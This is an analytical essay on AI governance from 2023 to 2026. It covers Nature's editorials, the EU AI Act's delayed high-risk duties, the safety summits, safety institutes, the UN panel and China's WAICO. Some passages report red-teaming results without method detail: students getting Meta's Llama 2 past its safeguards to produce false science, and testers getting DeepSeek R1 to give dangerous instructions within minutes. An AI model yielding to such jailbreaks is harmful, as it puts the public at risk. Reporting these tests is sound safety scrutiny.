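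*Nature* had an interest in the matter, since its editorial "Bring us your LLMs" was partly an invitation to submit papers to the journal. Slashdot's *Nature Journal Mandates Public Peer Review For All New Research Papers* reported that, for research papers submitted since June 2025, *Nature* publishes the referees' reports and authors' replies alongside each paper it accepts. This at least makes the journal's own process easier to check, because readers can see which questions a company answered and which it avoided. Submission is still voluntary, though, and a company has less reason to submit a paper if it has a lot to hide.

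### Heavy lifting and a delay

*Nature* published *How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits* online on 25 August 2026. According to its summary line, Europe's lawmakers are "doing a lot of the heavy lifting" while the world debates how to regulate AI. The listing gives no author or article type, so the piece may be a signed comment rather than an editorial.

The praise came a month after the same lawmakers had postponed some of the Act's most demanding rules. According to the law firm Cooley, their amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before many duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. The table shows which deadlines changed.

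| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to evaluate those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Stand-alone systems include those for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Products include medical devices. A biased recruitment program like the one in Mittelstadt and Wachter's example is therefore exempt from these duties for another 16 months.

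The delay may permanently exempt some AI systems. Under the original timetable, the Act applied to most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties took effect only if someone significantly modified them. If that cut-off moved along with the duties, a company could start selling a recruitment program in November 2027 and never have to meet them, as long as it made no significant changes to the program.

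This looks like the outcome that the editors had feared in 2023. The EU kept to its timetable for the most powerful models and postponed protection against biased decisions. But the reason legislators gave in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had nothing to do with extinction. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check them, which made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The amendment also addressed a present harm by banning AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

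Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, report that other commentators suspected pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted looser rules for American companies, and that campaign groups feared losing protections they had worked hard to win. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser objected to the certainty on both sides. They argue that nobody yet knows the long-term effects of AI, so lawmakers should expect to revise their rules as evidence comes in.

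That argument supports changing a rule that has failed better than it supports postponing one that nobody has tried. The EU will learn little about whether its duties reduce bias in hiring until employers have to follow them. The late standards are a better reason for delay, because a company can't easily prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to measure it. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to enforce the duties without them or postpone the duties again.

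## Safety summits, safety institutes and a world body for AI

The AI Act covers models sold in Europe, but most of the largest ones come from the United States and China, so governments have also tried to agree on AI safety internationally. Their first attempt was the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which Sunak had announced soon after the extinction statement. About 150 ministers, executives, academics and civil society leaders attended. More than two dozen countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, warning that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

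### What Bletchley produced

The declaration committed the countries to little beyond further cooperation. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists more practical results. Britain commissioned Bengio to lead a scientific report on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, with advice from experts representing the attending countries. It also launched what it called the world's first AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Companies at the summit agreed to let the institute test their models before release.

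That agreement was voluntary, and several participants thought governments would eventually have to turn such promises into law. Some suggested treating a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or testing models early in their training. The participants left these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France. The European Commission has since gained the power to demand the kind of access that the companies at Bletchley offered voluntarily.

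According to the British summary, participants also rejected the idea that extreme risks should crowd out present harms. They wanted governments to tackle bias, crime and false stories about elections as urgently as the dangers of frontier AI, and saw no need to choose between the two. However, the host wrote this account, and the commitments were less balanced than the discussion. The scientific report and the new testing arrangements both concerned frontier models. On present harms, the participants mostly welcomed work others were already doing, such as the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty covering human rights. The *Nature* editors could reasonably have cited Bletchley as evidence for their argument.

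It is unclear whether they did, or whether they published a verdict on any later summit. *Nature* did cover the week of the Bletchley summit in what appears to be a news report. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre whose director of strategy the journal quoted, summarised the report under the title *The world's week on AI safety*. The summary is mostly about British and American plans to give researchers access to powerful computers.

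The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, did respond, though its opinion does not indicate the journal's. Its president, Sir Adrian Smith, warned after attending the summit that hype about existential risk could distract from known problems such as privacy, biased decisions and misinformation. The week before the summit, the society had held a meeting with ministers and scientists on near-term risks. Postgraduate students there spent a few hours trying to get past the safeguards of Meta's Llama 2 model and got it to produce false scientific claims about climate change and COVID-19. Smith nevertheless called the Bletchley Declaration "a foundational document", so he evidently thought he could accept a mild form of the distraction argument and still support a summit on frontier AI.

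### From safety to impact

Governments next met in Seoul in May 2024. Shortly before, a group of leading AI scientists complained that world leaders had made too little progress in the six months since Bletchley. One of them, Jan Brauner, said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) that the field was treating safety and ethics "as an afterthought". The main scientific product at Seoul was an interim version of Bengio's report. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the summits were also meant to give companies a place to present and improve their safety plans.

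The full International AI Safety Report was ready for the Paris summit of February 2025. It summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending particular policies, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025). Britain's safety institute housed the report's staff, and the government promised to keep them until a permanent international institution could take over.

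Between the Seoul and Paris meetings, *Nature* published an unsigned editorial, *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it* (2024). According to its summary line, companies want machines with human-level intelligence, and "the safest and best results" will come if academic and industry scientists oversee the work together. Neither the title nor the summary mentions governments, but academics would probably need their help, because a university can't oversee a model if the developer refuses access. A safety institute could at least ask for access on the public's behalf.

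The hosts of the Paris meeting replaced "safety" in the summit's name with "action", and the agenda grew to include culture, society and the economy. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, reported that 60 signatories endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI but that the United States and Britain refused. Britain had started the series only 15 months earlier. In the same month as the Paris meeting, China launched what it described as its counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China was talking more concretely about catastrophic risks while investing heavily in AI.

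India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Officials expected a quarter of a million people at the conference and exhibition, and the guest list included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, Krishnan (2026) reported that experts warned against letting large technology companies influence the rules. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on international governance and gave smaller or regional meetings a better chance.

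The editors had made the same complaint about executives in 2023, but at that time they blamed doomsday talk for the executives' prominence. The organisers in New Delhi had dropped even the word "safety", yet executives were just as prominent. This case better fits Swoboda and colleagues' explanation that executives get a hearing because they have money and power.

The scientific work continued as the summits turned to other subjects. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the New Delhi meeting. According to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, the report's main conclusion was that there is a serious gap between the pace of AI and the ability to put effective safeguards in place. Bengio argued that an international agreement was now in every country's interest, as it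 had been with nuclear risks.

The United Nations has a separate panel of 40 experts, which is meant to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. UN secretary-general António Guterres presented the panel in New Delhi and called for "less hype, less fear", according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). The UN (2026) announced on 1 July that the experts had found, in a preliminary report, that safeguards were unable to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Governments that distrust a report run from London will find this warning harder to dismiss because the UN's experts come from every region.

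### The case for engaging with China

*Nature* published two pieces that winter in favour of international cooperation. The later one appeared in January 2026 as "Let 2026 be the year the world comes together for AI safety", with the print title *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026). It is probably an editorial, because it ran on page 7 and *Nature* prints its editorials near the front of the issue.

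The piece opens with figures from Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Countries passed at least 30 AI-related laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. American states passed 82 bills in 2024, so the worldwide count presumably excludes state laws. East Asia and the Pacific, Europe and the American states were the most active, while poorer countries did relatively little. The US federal government, meanwhile, was cancelling its own work on AI policy and challenging the states' laws.

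These numbers show that lawmakers are busy, but a law that pays for AI research and one that bans a dangerous product count equally. Seventy laws could also leave companies with seventy different sets of rules. The figures therefore support the title's call for countries to come together, but give little idea of what the countries should agree on.

The earlier piece, "China is leading the world on AI governance: other countries must engage", was more specific. It appeared in late 2025 and urged other governments to "get on board" with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed that July. It is less certain that this piece was an editorial. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, called it an "op-ed" and referred to its "authors", terms that would better suit a signed article by outsiders.

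Some of the people most worried about extinction also favour engagement with China. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American non-profit that has warned about superhuman AI for many years. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements and argues that Beijing has signalled its willingness to cooperate since at least 2017. Such statements are easy to make, and a collection of promising ones can't show how China would behave if an agreement required sacrifices.

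Colville looked at Chinese models instead. *Nature* had quoted a scientist who called DeepSeek the most regulated AI company in the world, but Colville and colleagues took about five minutes to get its R1 model to give dangerous instructions that a safe chatbot would refuse. They used a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. A chatbot from Alibaba failed the same way. Colville contrasts this with tests by Britain's safety institute, in which the safeguards on some models took up to seven hours to break. That was the upper end of the institute's results, so the comparison exaggerates the usual difference. But DeepSeek's own figures also show a difference, with attacks succeeding up to three times as often as on comparable models.

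The tests are a good reason to doubt that China's many regulations have made its models safe, but a poor reason to avoid talking to China. Anyone can download R1, so its weak safeguards are also a problem for other countries, which they can't solve without Chinese developers. Colville accepts that China has to be "at the table" but objects to letting it lead. *Nature*'s title combines the claims that other countries should engage with China and that they should follow it, though the case for engaging is much stronger.

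Colville also distrusts China's motives. Its 2017 AI plan put international status first among the benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. According to an expert commentary published with a recent Chinese safety framework, the framework would help to win foreign trust and prepare Chinese AI to "expand globally". But self-interest is normal in this field. Britain advertised its technology sector when it announced its own safety summit. It is more useful to ask what China does when safety conflicts with its commercial plans.

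Colville's test case is open-weight models such as R1, which are hard to protect from misuse. Xi Jinping, China's president, promised more open-source cooperation in November 2025, and Colville concluded that a reversal was impossible. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) has since cited reports that Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models. China's government may be more flexible than Colville thought, although its reported aim was to keep valuable technology in the country rather than to prevent misuse.

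### WAICO after its launch

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS). Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* counts China among the 29. The founders include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Senegal, Pakistan and Russia, and Chatham House describes all of them as Global South countries.

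*Nature*'s advice to join had therefore failed to persuade the United States, Britain and the members of the EU, none of which were among the founders. They have most of the experience outside China of testing and regulating advanced models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026) reports that people see the organisation as a rival to American-led efforts. Indonesia and Pakistan had plenty to gain from joining, because Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and new centres for applying AI.

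Their absence may matter most in poorer countries, where the January piece found little AI legislation. A government with no rules of its own may well adopt whatever WAICO recommends. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute has roughly this concern. On its commentary site, The Strategist, *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* calls the 29 signatures "an impressive achievement" but warns that China wants to export standards that ignore human and political rights. A Lawfare article had made a similar argument in December 2025, pointing to the censorship built into DeepSeek's model.

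The Strategist also doubts that WAICO will last. It cites the treaty against weapons in space that China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which won little support. The comparison is weak because WAICO already has members and offers them training, whereas an arms treaty asks governments to give something up. A better test would be whether members stay once WAICO asks them to restrict something profitable.

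The Strategist argues that democracies should strengthen AI governance together before China can write the rules, which leaves open whether they should join WAICO. Membership would let them argue over the rules from inside, but it would also lend the organisation some of their credibility. Chatham House doesn't settle the question either. Its August article focuses more on whether China can keep its models attractive abroad and cope with job losses at home, where some 320 million people work in the gig economy without proper employment protection.

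China and Western researchers may also mean different things by safety. At the conference where he launched WAICO, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". A contributor to *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, thinks this was Xi's first known mention of that risk specifically in connection with AI, but says it is unclear whether China's leaders share foreign researchers' fear of systems that pursue their own goals. Chatham House adds that "human control" in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies. A promise to keep AI under control could therefore include stopping chatbots from criticising the party, as well as stopping them from escaping their developers' control.

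On the day of the signing in Shanghai, *Nature* published *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026), about the influence Britain is gaining through its AI-safety community. The listing does not give the article type, so it may be a news report rather than an editorial.

In October, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to oversee advanced AI, after cyberattacks exposed weaknesses in how companies test and contain their models (*Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*, The News International, 2026). Such a body would need access to the most powerful models, most of which are made by American companies. The UN's panel writes reports, and the training courses and centres that Xi has offered through WAICO would not give anyone access to those models.
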